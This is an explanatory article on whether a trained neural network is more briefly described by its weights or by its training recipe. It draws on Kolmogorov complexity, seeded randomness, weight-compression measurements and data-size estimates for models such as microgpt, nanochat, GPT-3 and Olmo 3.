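# Training Recipe or Weights: The Shortest Description of a Trained Neural Network

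## Weights, recipes and description length

A trained neural network is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.6 billion of them. At two bytes each, they fill a 3.2-gigabyte file that looks very much like noise. Yet a fairly short program can produce such a file. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which about 8,000 lines of code train a small ChatGPT-style model. Twelve hours of training on a rented machine produce a model slightly better than GPT-2. At 40 characters a line, the code takes up about a third of a megabyte, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of the GPT-2 file.

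A trained neural network can be described by listing its weights or by giving its training recipe, which consists of the code, the settings, the data in order, the random seed and the environment in which the code runs. Which description is shorter depends on whether the recipe has to include the data, since nanochat's code is useless without a large body of text. It also depends on whether the description must reproduce the exact weights or only a network that does the same job, and on whether computing time is ignored.

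Some training recipes include hardly any data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play games from their rules and from playing against itself, with no human examples. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, yet the trained network is large and plays at a superhuman level. Because a short program can produce the network, measuring it by the shortest such program implies that it contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues think this measure misses something.

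The same question applies to the human genome. Does it resemble a list of the brain's weights, or a recipe from which development and learning produce them? At roughly 750 megabytes, it is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The answer matters for AI forecasting. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, ranks her report as the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. Under one of her hypotheses, such a model would have about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. If the genome is a recipe, its length may be a poor guide to a parameter count.

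### From seed to final weights

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant (also counted as a weight here), and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture, which specifies how the units are connected, takes a few lines to state, and the weights make up nearly all the rest of the network's description.

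Karpathy's *microgpt* fits a complete training run into 200 lines of Python, and the run is small enough to follow. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), the network has 4,192 weights and learns from 32,000 real first names to produce plausible ones, one character at a time.

The program first sets a seed, a short number that fixes all the later "random" choices. Here it is 42, and as *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains, the same seed gives the same choices in the same order on every run. From the seed the program draws small random starting values for the weights and shuffles the names. Then it takes one name at a time. The network assigns a probability to each possible next character, and the program computes the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct character shrinks. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change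 if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Microgpt uses a refinement called Adam, which smooths and rescales the gradients. Microgpt also shrinks the step size steadily during training. The weights after 1,000 steps are the final weights. By then the loss has fallen from about 3.3 to about 2.37. Guessing blindly among 27 symbols would give a loss of 3.30 (the natural logarithm of 27), and a loss of 2.37 is equivalent to guessing blindly among about 11.

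Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990), in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give the example of a single unit learning the exclusive-or function. If all its weights start at zero, learning can stop even though better settings exist. Starting from small random weights moves the network off such balancing points, but it also makes the trained network harder to reproduce. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld contrast this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a program that labels each new case by looking up the most similar training examples. Anyone with that program and the data can build an identical classifier, whereas reproducing a neural network also requires the random choices.

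### Counting the bits

To compare a list of weights with a recipe, we have to treat both as messages. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) describe a sender and a receiver who agree beforehand on a decoding method D. The sender transmits a string of bits y, and the receiver computes D(y) to recover the object x. The description length of x under D is the number of bits in the shortest y for which D(y) = x.

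Kolmogorov complexity takes a general-purpose computer as the decoder. Write U for the computer and |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x,

the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. In the usual version the program must also mark its own end, so that the receiver knows when to stop reading. Regular objects have low complexity. In a tiny programming language that he designed for this purpose, Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, writes a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones in a row; the everyday compressor gzip needs 344 bits for the same output. An object with no regularity at all costs about its own length, because a program can always just contain the object and copy it out. In Tromp's language the copying instruction takes four bits, provided the receiver can tell where the input ends. A plain list of the weights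 is a description of this copying kind.

Shannon's older theory measures the average information from a random source, so it requires a probability distribution over possible messages. Kolmogorov's measure applies to a single object, such as a particular file of weights, without requiring a probability distribution over other possible files.

Often the receiver already has some useful information, y, which the message can leave out. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Microgpt shows how much y can affect the length of the message. Its 4,192 weights take about 34 kilobytes at Python's standard 64 bits each, and its 200 lines of code take perhaps 8. If the receiver already has the names used as training data, the recipe is much shorter than the weights. If the sender has to include all 32,000 names, at about seven bytes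 each, the recipe grows to more than 200 kilobytes and the weights are shorter. But training takes 1,000 steps with one name per step, so the sender needs to include only the 1,000 names used. Those take about 7 kilobytes, which brings the recipe to about 15 kilobytes, less than half the size of the weights.

These sums left out the Python interpreter, which is larger than everything else in the example. The theory accounts for this with a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi show that switching between any two general-purpose languages changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. In their example, adding a Java-to-LISP translator, written in LISP, to the front of the shortest Java program for an object x gives a LISP description of x. The translator has the same length for every x, and a translator in the other direction gives the matching bound.

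The constant can be small. Tromp's universal machine, a program that runs any other program in his language, is 232 bits long, and his interpreter for another minimal language, Brainfuck, is 829 bits. Working software is much larger, but a few hundred megabytes of libraries are still small next to a model of several hundred gigabytes, and the same copy works for every model. For a model the size of microgpt, the constant outweighs the difference being measured unless both descriptions treat Python as given.

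A harder problem is that no program can compute K. Running every program in order of length until one prints x fails because some programs never halt, and no general test identifies them in advance. A proof by contradiction rules out every other method too. Suppose a program of 7 billion bits could compute K for every string. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings, shortest first, and print the first one whose complexity is at least 8 billion bits. The extended program would be barely longer than 7 billion bits, but it would print a string that no program shorter than 8 billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist.

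Upper bounds are relatively easy to find, because the length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on the complexity of x. Lower bounds are nearly impossible to prove. By a counting argument, fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by 20 bits or more, so almost all strings are close to incompressible. Yet Gregory Chaitin proved that any given proof system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. Any figure for the complexity of a real network is therefore an upper bound, and nobody can prove that a much shorter description does not exist.

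### Long sequences from short seeds

Training programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a short seed. A toy version: take a number from 0 to 15, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, this gives

6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7,

and then the cycle repeats. Written out, the sixteen numbers take 64 bits. The seed takes four, and the rule is one line however long the sequence runs.

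The toy generator's output is easy to tell from random numbers because even and odd numbers alternate. Cryptographers have a much stricter requirement. A generator must stretch k bits into n bits so that no algorithm with a reasonable (polynomial) running time can tell the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that they do. As Finzi and colleagues describe, the generator in JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. The results look random to anyone without the key.

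The generator's n output bits have a complexity of at most about k bits plus a constant for the generator's code, and the program that produces them is fast. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer with limited computing time who lacks the seed still needs nearly n bits to describe them. A compressor's failure to shrink a file is therefore weak evidence that the file's K is high. A network's weights before training are an example, because they come entirely from such a generator. Microgpt's 4,192 starting values look like noise, but a few lines of code with the seed 42 reproduce them.

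### Exact weights, same function, same performance

The length of the shortest description also depends on what the receiver must reconstruct. The strictest target is the exact weights, bit for bit. A looser target is a network that gives the same output for every possible input. Looser still is a network that scores similarly on the task but may give different answers in individual cases. Relaxing the target never lengthens the shortest description by more than a small constant, because the exact weights also meet the looser targets. People often quote a length for one target as though it held for another.

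A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to separate the first two. Let the units compute

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−x + 3),

and let the output be 4h₁ + 5h₂. Stored in the order input weights, constants, output weights, the file reads

2, −1, −1, 3, 4, 5.

Now swap the two hidden units, and let each keep its own connections. The file becomes

−1, 2, 3, −1, 5, 4,

which differs from the first in all six places. At x = 1 the original network gives 4·1 + 5·2 = 14, and the swapped one gives 5·2 + 4·1 = 14. The two agree at every other input as well, because the only change is the order in which the same terms enter a sum.

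*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general form for a two-layer network W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights and σ is the fixed function inside the units. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way leaves the outputs unchanged. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) shows that with several hidden layers, the number of equivalent files is the product of the factorials of the layer widths, provided no two units in a layer are identical. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes both this symmetry and a second one, found in ReLU networks. Multiplying everything entering a unit by a positive number and dividing everything leaving it by the same number does not change the function. In the toy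 network, the first unit's incoming weights of 2 and −1 and outgoing weight of 4 could also be 4, −2 and 2.

A network has an enormous number of equivalent files, but removing this redundancy saves few bits. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in 1,000 factorial ways, and specifying one order takes about 8,500 bits. If each unit has 1,000 incoming weights of 16 bits, the layer takes 16 million bits, so the arbitrary order accounts for about 0.05% of them.

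Random weights can create a larger gap between the complexity of a weight file and that of the function it computes. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) observes that a network with random weights has high complexity as a list of numbers, though its function may be simple, and cites evidence that random networks tend to compute simple functions.

The loosest target is any network that classifies every training example correctly, and describing one doesn't require gradient updates. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers all the weight settings that meet this target. A sender can draw complete sets of weights from a pseudorandom generator until one fits, then send the seed and the number of draws. If one setting in a billion fits, the number of draws takes about 30 bits, however many weights the network has, but the receiver must repeat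 roughly a billion draws. A network that fits the training examples may still do poorly on new ones. The message also describes whichever fitting network was drawn first, so it doesn't help someone who wants the exact weights from a particular training run.

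## Why trained weights look like random bits

The simplest way to shorten a list of weights is to run it through a lossless compressor, a program whose output expands back into exactly the same bits. How much this saves depends on the number format. Large language models commonly store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, give the rule that turns the 16 bits into a number:

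weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The bits 1 01111000 0110000 encode a weight of about −0.0107. The sign bit makes the weight negative. The exponent field is 120, which gives a factor of 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. The mantissa gives a factor of 1.0110000 in binary, or 1.375, so the weight is −1.375/128. The exponent fixes the weight's size to within a factor of two, and the mantissa places it within that range, here in steps of 1/16,384.

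### Which bits a compressor can shorten

Weight compressors save space by giving shorter codes to more common values. Suppose only four exponents occurred, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 would take 1.75 bits on average, whereas BF16 always uses eight. This method is called Huffman coding. The average of 1.75 bits equals the entropy of these probabilities, which is the lowest average any code can reach when it encodes one exponent at a time.

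Real exponents are nearly as lopsided. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 40 of the 256 possible values occur in the language models they examined, with an entropy of about 2.6 bits. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) analysed, the three most common exponents cover more than 67% of the weights, and the seven most common cover more than 95%. Signs and mantissas, by contrast, have close to the maximum entropy for their length. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1 bit for the sign and 6.97 bits for the seven-bit mantissa.

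So roughly eight of the 16 bits are hard to compress, and the other eight shrink to fewer than three. Zhang and colleagues' compressor, DFloat11, reduced 15 language models to between 10.87 and 11.49 bits per weight. It shrank Llama 3.1 405B from 812 gigabytes to 551. Compressors that search for repeated strings of bytes do far worse. *ZipNN* (2024) reports that two popular ones, LZ4 and Snappy, saved nothing.

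Later work has made compression faster without making the files much smaller. Bravo and colleagues compared three specialised compressors on Qwen 3.5 2B, a 2026 model. Their figures work out to about 10.9 bits per weight for DFloat11, 10.7 for ZipNN and 10.6 for NeuralZip. They also looked for patterns among neighbouring weights by treating four adjacent exponents as a single symbol, which lowered the entropy by 0.016 to 0.429 bits per exponent, depending on the model.

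Lossless compression saves less on formats with smaller exponent fields. *Huff-LLM* (2025) puts ZipNN's savings at 17% to 33%, with the higher figures for BF16 and the lower ones for FP16, which is also 16 bits but has only five exponent bits. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed language models already stored at eight bits per weight and saved 9.8% to 14.8%. Lossy quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, can shrink a file much further, but the receiver then gets different weights, so the smaller file is not an exact description of the original ones.

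### Untrained weights compress just as well

Yang and colleagues see the one-third saving as a result of learning. They attribute the narrow range of exponents to training, which adds up a long series of noisy updates. Bravo and colleagues also suspect that the cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *LCT* that exponents can have low entropy without training. They took numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve from which programs often draw starting weights, and rounded them to BF16. The exponents have an entropy of 2.545 bits, slightly less than in most trained models.

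| Field | Bits stored | Entropy in trained models (Bravo and colleagues) | Entropy in Gaussian noise (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Exponent | 8 | 2.7–3.3 | 2.5 |
| Mantissa | 7 | 6.97 | 6.92 |
| Total | 16 | 10.7–11.3 | 10.5 |

Because of the number format, a handful of exponents covers nearly all the weights, with or without training. Each exponent covers a range of sizes twice as wide as the exponent below it. Near zero, where a bell curve is almost flat, each step down in exponent halves the number of weights. Above the typical size, the curve falls quickly, so few weights have larger exponents. Bravo and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Over the first 1,000 updates of several networks, the optimizer Adam tended to raise the exponents' entropy, while AdamW and Muon left it fairly stable.

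A billion untrained weights, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a 64-bit seed, fill 2 gigabytes in BF16. Zhu and colleagues used the compressor ZipNN to shrink a similar file, about half as large and generated with the seed 0, by a factor of 1.511. At that rate, the 2 gigabytes would shrink to 1.32. Gemma 3 1B, a trained language model, also fills 2 gigabytes, and in Bravo and colleagues' tests ZipNN reduced it to 1.33, almost the same compressed size as the untrained weights.

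Yet the noise has a short description. A program that sets the seed, draws a billion numbers, rounds them and writes them to disk takes perhaps 200 characters. With eight bytes for the seed, the description is about 1,700 bits, compared with 10.6 billion for the compressed file, provided the receiver has the same random-number library.

ZipNN does not find this description because it only counts how often each exponent occurs, and those counts don't help identify the seed. Someone who guessed how the file was made could try every seed, but there are 2⁶⁴ of them, and at a billion seeds a second the search could take 585 years. The definition of K ignores computing time, so the length of this search doesn't affect K. Failing to compress a file therefore does not show that it has high Kolmogorov complexity.

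### Random choices in the trained network

Training does not remove the randomness. A final weight is its starting value plus the sum of its updates, and both depend on chance. The starting value comes from the generator. Each update uses the gradient from a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient over the whole dataset, and the error depends on which examples are in the batch. Shifting the weight of −0.0107 above by 0.00006 is enough to change its last mantissa bit. Two runs with different seeds usually differ by much more than that, so many of the mantissa's bits reflect the random choices made in one run.

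These accidents also affect what a network does. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models trained on identical data produced distinguishable outputs when they differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the data. The influence of the starting weights was strong early on and faded as training continued towards a trillion tokens (word fragments), but it may not vanish. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which trained models kept traces of their seed, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proposes using such traces to identify a model's ancestry. Its method feeds random noise to two models and checks whether the same output dimensions are unusually high in both.

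Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld argued in 1990 that this random information contaminates the network. A learner that makes no random choices cannot produce a function more complex than its program and data combined. Random choices can push the function past that limit. They imagine a learner that finds the parity rule for 32-bit inputs (whether the number of ones is odd or even) but makes 10,000 random exceptions. The rule takes only a few words to state, but specifying which 10,000 of the 4 billion possible inputs are exceptions takes about 200,000 bits.

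Their general bound, for a function f that a training procedure learns from some data, is

expected K(f) ≤ K(data) + K(procedure) + H(f | data),

where H is the entropy of the functions that training might produce from those data. If training were equally likely to end in any of 1,024 functions, H would be 10 bits. They proposed to remove this last term by training many copies of the network with different random choices and averaging their outputs. The average over infinitely many copies no longer depends on any one copy's luck. The program, the data and a short instruction to replicate and average determine it completely.

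They tested the idea on a small artificial task. Each network had two inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, and had to tell points on the left of a line from points on the right. They flipped a tenth of the labels and blurred the positions. They trained 20 networks on the same 200 points from different starting weights, and lost three to a disk failure. On 1,000 new points, the remaining 17 made between 205 and 254 errors, with a mean of 223. The average of the 17 networks made 200 errors, fewer than any single network.

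A perfect classifier would have made 170 errors, so averaging removed 23 of the typical network's 53 excess errors. Some of the remaining 30 may come from using 17 copies instead of infinitely many, but all the copies were trained on the same wrong labels, and averaging cannot correct a mistake they share. A network with no hidden units, which can only separate the classes with a straight line, made 169 errors, so choosing a simpler network helped more on this task than averaging out the randomness.

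If every random choice comes from a 64-bit seed and the rest of the procedure is deterministic, the message can include the seed, and the last term of the bound is at most 64 bits. The parity learner's 10,000 exceptions would then add 64 bits to the description instead of 200,000. The exceptions would still hurt generalization, because an exception that comes from a seed is just as wrong as one that comes from a coin toss. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's test therefore supports their claim that arbitrary choices hurt performance, but it does not show that the trained networks have high K.

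Some of the noise in training does not come from a random seed. Zhu and colleagues trained the same network with and without their lossless compression, which should not affect the result, and the final losses were 3.27978 and 3.27981. They attribute the difference to rounding that varies from run to run. A recipe that does not control this variation does not determine the weights.

### No proof of high complexity

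Chaitin's theorem implies that no one can prove that a particular weight file of realistic size has no short description, for much the same reason that K is uncomputable. If such proofs existed, a program of perhaps a few thousand bits could search all possible proofs for one that some file has a complexity above 10 billion bits, and then print that file. The program would itself be a short description of the file, which would contradict the proof.

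The counting argument does not help either, because it applies to files picked at random, and a training program produced this one. Nobody can rule out that the true K of Gemma 3 1B is thousands of times smaller than ZipNN's 1.33 gigabytes.

### Estimates from the weights alone

Some researchers have tried to get closer to K than an ordinary compressor does. They rely on a theorem that links an object's complexity to the probability that a randomly chosen program prints it:

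K(x) ≈ −log₂ (probability of printing x).

If one random program in 1,000 prints a pattern, that pattern has a complexity of about 10 bits, give or take a constant. Researchers estimated these probabilities by running vast numbers of very small programs and counting how often each output appeared. The largest practical table took 26 trillion programs and 450 days of processor time, according to *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The tables used for weight matrices cover grids of at most four by four bits.

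The block decomposition method extends the table to larger objects. It cuts a matrix of zeros and ones into such grids and computes

score = sum over distinct blocks of (table value + log₂ of the number of occurrences).

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, applied this score to small networks whose weights take only two values. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with 200 training runs for each of five network sizes. The score fell along with the training loss, and correlated with it more strongly than the plain entropy of the blocks did. In the smallest networks, the correlation was 0.72 to 0.81 for the score and 0.45 to 0.53 for entropy. The gap was much smaller in the largest networks, where the correlation was 0.91 for the score and 0.85 to 0.87 for entropy.

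The correlations are less impressive than they look, because Sakabe and colleagues smoothed and rescaled the curves first, and any two smooth curves that both fall during training will correlate strongly. When they trained networks on random inputs with random labels, which the networks could only memorize, the score still correlated with the loss at 0.72 to 0.77, and entropy correlated slightly more strongly. This result does support their narrower claim that the score's advantage over entropy depends on structure in the data.

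Bakhtiarifard and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary weights and called the result QuBD. It rounds each weight to one of 256 evenly spaced levels, so each weight takes eight bits. All the first bits form one matrix of zeros and ones, all the second bits another, and so on. QuBD scores each matrix and adds the scores. The researchers report the total as a percentage of the score for random weights.

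They trained four networks of 0.6 to 13.7 million weights to classify pictures of clothing. With more training examples, accuracy rose and the score fell, reaching about 5% of its starting value in the largest network. In another run, the score rose again once the network began to overfit, improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. They also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalizes only much later. The score stayed high until the network generalized and then kept falling. Across 100 pretrained image models, the drop was concentrated in the leading bits, while the lowest bits scored about the same as random ones. This agrees with the mantissa entropies that compressor designers measured.

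The score may well be useful for tracking training progress, but it has serious faults as an estimate of K, starting with the baseline. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues treat random starting weights as highly complex and give them a score of 100%. If the weights were generated from a seed, their actual K is a couple of thousand bits at most. A fall in the score from 100% to 5% therefore doesn't show that K fell. K may even have risen as training added information from the data.

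The score depends on which blocks occur and how often, but not on where they are, so it also isn't the length of any message from which a receiver could rebuild the weights. A matrix made of 1,000 copies of one block and 1,000 of another gets the same score whether the blocks alternate or appear in random order, although a receiver would need nearly 2,000 more bits to rebuild a typical random order. The problem is worse for large networks because only 65,536 different four-by-four blocks exist. Once most of them have appeared, the score grows only through the logarithms of their counts. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues discuss this saturation, and add that scoring the eight matrices separately may overstate complexity by missing what they share.

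The rounding step could also explain part of the drop in the score, even if training created no new pattern in the arrangement of the weights. QuBD spaces its 256 levels evenly between the smallest and the largest weight. If training produces a few unusually large weights, the levels are farther apart and most other weights round to just a few of them. The leading bits of those weights are then nearly the same, which lowers the score.

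## How long the recipe is once the data are counted

Compressors and block scores both start from the finished weights. The people who trained the network also know how the weights came about, and they can send that instead. If training always turns the same inputs into the same weights, a receiver who reruns it gets the same file. The length of the recipe is then an upper bound on the complexity of the weights:

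K(weights) ≤ |code| + |settings| + K(data) + |seed| + c

The bars show length in bits. The code defines the network, the loss and the training loop. The settings are the numbers the code reads, such as the number of layers and the step size, and they are short even for a large model. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because the institute released the data and code along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fits the architecture and training settings of two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, into a few short tables. The settings also have to include decisions that people made during training. For example, the team stretched the second half of the smaller model's step-size schedule and ended the larger model's first stage at 5.5 trillion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion. Each such decision adds about a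 line.

With a seed, the recipe doesn't need to list the order of the training documents. Olmo's main training mix contains 3.87 billion documents, and specifying one particular order for them would take about 15 gigabytes, roughly as much as the smaller model's weights. A few lines of shuffling code and an eight-byte seed produce the same order. For the larger model, the team ran the second stage of training twice, with different seeds for the data order, and averaged the two sets of weights, which adds one seed and one line to the recipe.

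The constant c covers the interpreter and the libraries, plus a few bits to mark where each part of the message ends. It can include a lot of code. According to Karpathy's documentation, nanochat has 8,304 lines of code and another 2,004 lines in a file that only lists the outside packages.

The remaining term, K(data), can be replaced by the size of a losslessly compressed copy of the data, because the inequality needs only an upper bound. Listing the weights at 16 bits each gives a second bound, K(weights) ≤ 16 × (number of weights) + a constant. A recipe longer than this list is still a valid description of the weights, but it doesn't tighten the bound on their complexity.

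### A hundred lines of code and a million photographs

In a 2019 paper, *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording compare a network's training recipe with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about many kinds of objects. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its connections or its tuning (which inputs each unit responds to). They conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise much simpler than the circuits they produce. They want neuroscience to concentrate more on those rules.

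The 100 lines of code do not include the training photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used network for recognizing objects, has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 51 megabytes at 16 bits each. Its usual training set, ImageNet, has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories and takes up roughly 140 gigabytes. The code alone is thousands of times shorter than the weights, but a recipe that includes the photographs is more than 2,000 times longer than the weights.

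A receiver who already has the photographs, but not their labels, needs about 10 bits per photograph to learn which of the 1,000 categories it belongs to. The labels total 1.6 megabytes, so the recipe is again much shorter than the weights. When the photographs are included, they make up most of the recipe's length. Anyone with a camera and enough time could take similar photographs, but not reproduce the originals bit for bit.

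Lillicrap and Kording's main claim still holds when the data are counted, because it is about understanding, and a person can understand a learning rule without looking at a million photographs. Their comparison of sizes is weaker. It shows that the code is compact, but the code doesn't determine the weights without the data. The same condition applies to their inference about brains, where experience takes the place of the photographs.

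### Sixty bits per parameter

For language models, the comparison is easiest per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text, and their result became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) still states training budgets as multiples of this ratio, and nanochat's documentation uses it to calculate how much text to download.

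A language model can compress text because it assigns a probability p to each possible next token. A suitable code then uses about −log₂ p bits for the token that comes next, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured this code length for 80 models on text collected in July 2026, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Olmo 3 32B compressed news articles to 8.05% of their original size, or 0.64 bits per byte.

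To convert this to bits per token, multiply by the average number of bytes in a token, as in the formula that *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives. Ettinger and colleagues report a pool of web text with 36.5 trillion bytes and 8.14 trillion tokens, or about 4.5 bytes per token. So

0.64 bits per byte × 4.5 bytes per token ≈ 2.9 bits per token.

The figure varies somewhat with the text and the model, but three bits per token is a fair round number. On English fiction, Olmo 3 32B reached only 9.60%, or 3.4 bits by the same conversion. On news, the best of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, reached 7.46%, or about 2.7 bits.

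At 20 tokens per parameter, the training data take about 60 bits per parameter, while a stored weight takes 16, or about 11 after lossless compression. The code adds very little to this, so the full recipe is nearly four times as long as the uncompressed weights and more than five times as long as the compressed ones.

The figure of 60 bits is too low, because Tan and colleagues leave out the size of the model that does the compressing. A receiver would need that model, the 64-gigabyte Olmo 3 32B, to unpack the text. If Olmo 3 32B is also the model that the sender wants to describe, the message already contains its weights and the recipe is unnecessary. Prequential coding avoids this problem by compressing each batch with the model trained so far. The usual compressed files are much larger. Willison puts nanochat's training data at about 24 gigabytes, the size of the compressed files that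 the program downloads. That is about 340 bits for each of the model's 561 million parameters.

### Why the full recipe is so long

The full recipe is long because it describes the dataset as well as the network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* that the conditional complexity K(model|data) is zero for a receiver who knows the starting weights and the training procedure, since running the procedure on the data gives the model. For that receiver, a description of the data therefore describes both the data and the model.

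The full training text cannot be recovered from the trained model if the text really needs more bits than the weights can hold. A 16-bit weight holds at most 16 bits, so if the text needs 60 bits per parameter, at least 44 of them are missing from the weights. A recipe that includes the data sends those bits even to someone who only wants the model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes codes that transmit the exact training data for the same reason, since their length grows with the dataset however little the model learns from it.

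A model with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few examples must be highly compressible, even though its weights look like any other model's, because the starting weights come from a seed and the examples are short. If the training data take three bits per token, the recipe is shorter than a list of 16-bit weights when training uses fewer than about five tokens per parameter.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, falls below that line. It has 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The tokens take about 109 gigabytes at 2.9 bits each, and including Olmo 3 32B to unpack them brings the message to about 173 gigabytes. GPT-3's weights take 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each and would probably take about 240 after lossless compression. So the full recipe, including the data, is probably the shorter description of GPT-3. Developers have since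 moved towards more data per parameter, which makes the list of weights more likely to be shorter.

### The count for Olmo 3

Olmo 3 used far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its first stage, 100 billion in its second and 50 billion in a third stage that taught it to handle long documents. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion, 100 billion (used twice) and 100 billion tokens in the same three stages. The table compares both models with two versions of nanochat. The compressed sizes are estimates that assume all the text compresses at the rate Olmo 3 32B achieves on news, and they exclude the size of the model that does the compressing.

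| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Tokens per parameter | Training text | Text after compression | Compressed text per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, 561 million parameters | 1.1 GB | 20 | 54 GB | 4.3 GB | 62 bits |
| nanochat, 1.9 billion parameters | 3.8 GB | 20 | 182 GB | 15 GB | 62 bits |
| Olmo 3 7B | 14 GB | 870 | 27 TB | 2.2 TB | 2,500 bits |
| Olmo 3 32B | 64 GB | 177 | 26 TB | 2.1 TB | 510 bits |

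The compressed text is about 32 times the size of the weights for the larger Olmo model and about 157 times for the smaller one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) calculates the uncompressed size differently, by storing each token as a four-byte number. This gives 23.7 terabytes for the 7B model's first stage, close to the 26.6 terabytes that the same tokens take up as text.

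The code adds little to the recipe's length. All of nanochat, including its web interface, is 333,989 characters, or about a third of a megabyte. Olmo's code is spread over several public repositories, with separate tools for training, filtering and removing duplicates. Even 100 megabytes of code would be less than 1% of the size of the smaller model's weights.

Two features of the Olmo data should make them easier to compress than the table suggests. First, scientific papers and code make up about a fifth of the main mix, and both compress better than news. Adjusting for their shares lowers the totals by less than a tenth. Second, the team used some of the best material several times, up to about seven, and a sender needs to transmit a repeated document only once. Repetition could matter more, but even if every document had appeared seven times, the larger model's first stage would still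 contain almost 800 billion distinct tokens. These would take up about 285 gigabytes after compression, more than four times the size of the weights.

However, a single recipe can describe more than one set of weights. The larger model's first stage consisted of about 656,000 updates, each on 8.4 million tokens, and each update produced a different 64-gigabyte file of weights. The recipe plus a 20-bit step number describes any of these files, which would take up 42 petabytes if stored separately. For more than about 32 of them, the recipe, including the data, is shorter than the files themselves, unless the sender finds a good way to encode only the differences between them.

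### When the receiver already has the data

If the data are side information, they drop out of the message:

K(weights|data) ≤ |code| + |settings| + |seed| + c.

The recipe for the smaller nanochat model takes up a third of a megabyte, while the weights take up 1.1 gigabytes, about 3,400 times as much. The saving grows with the model, because doubling the number of layers adds weights but changes only one setting in the code.

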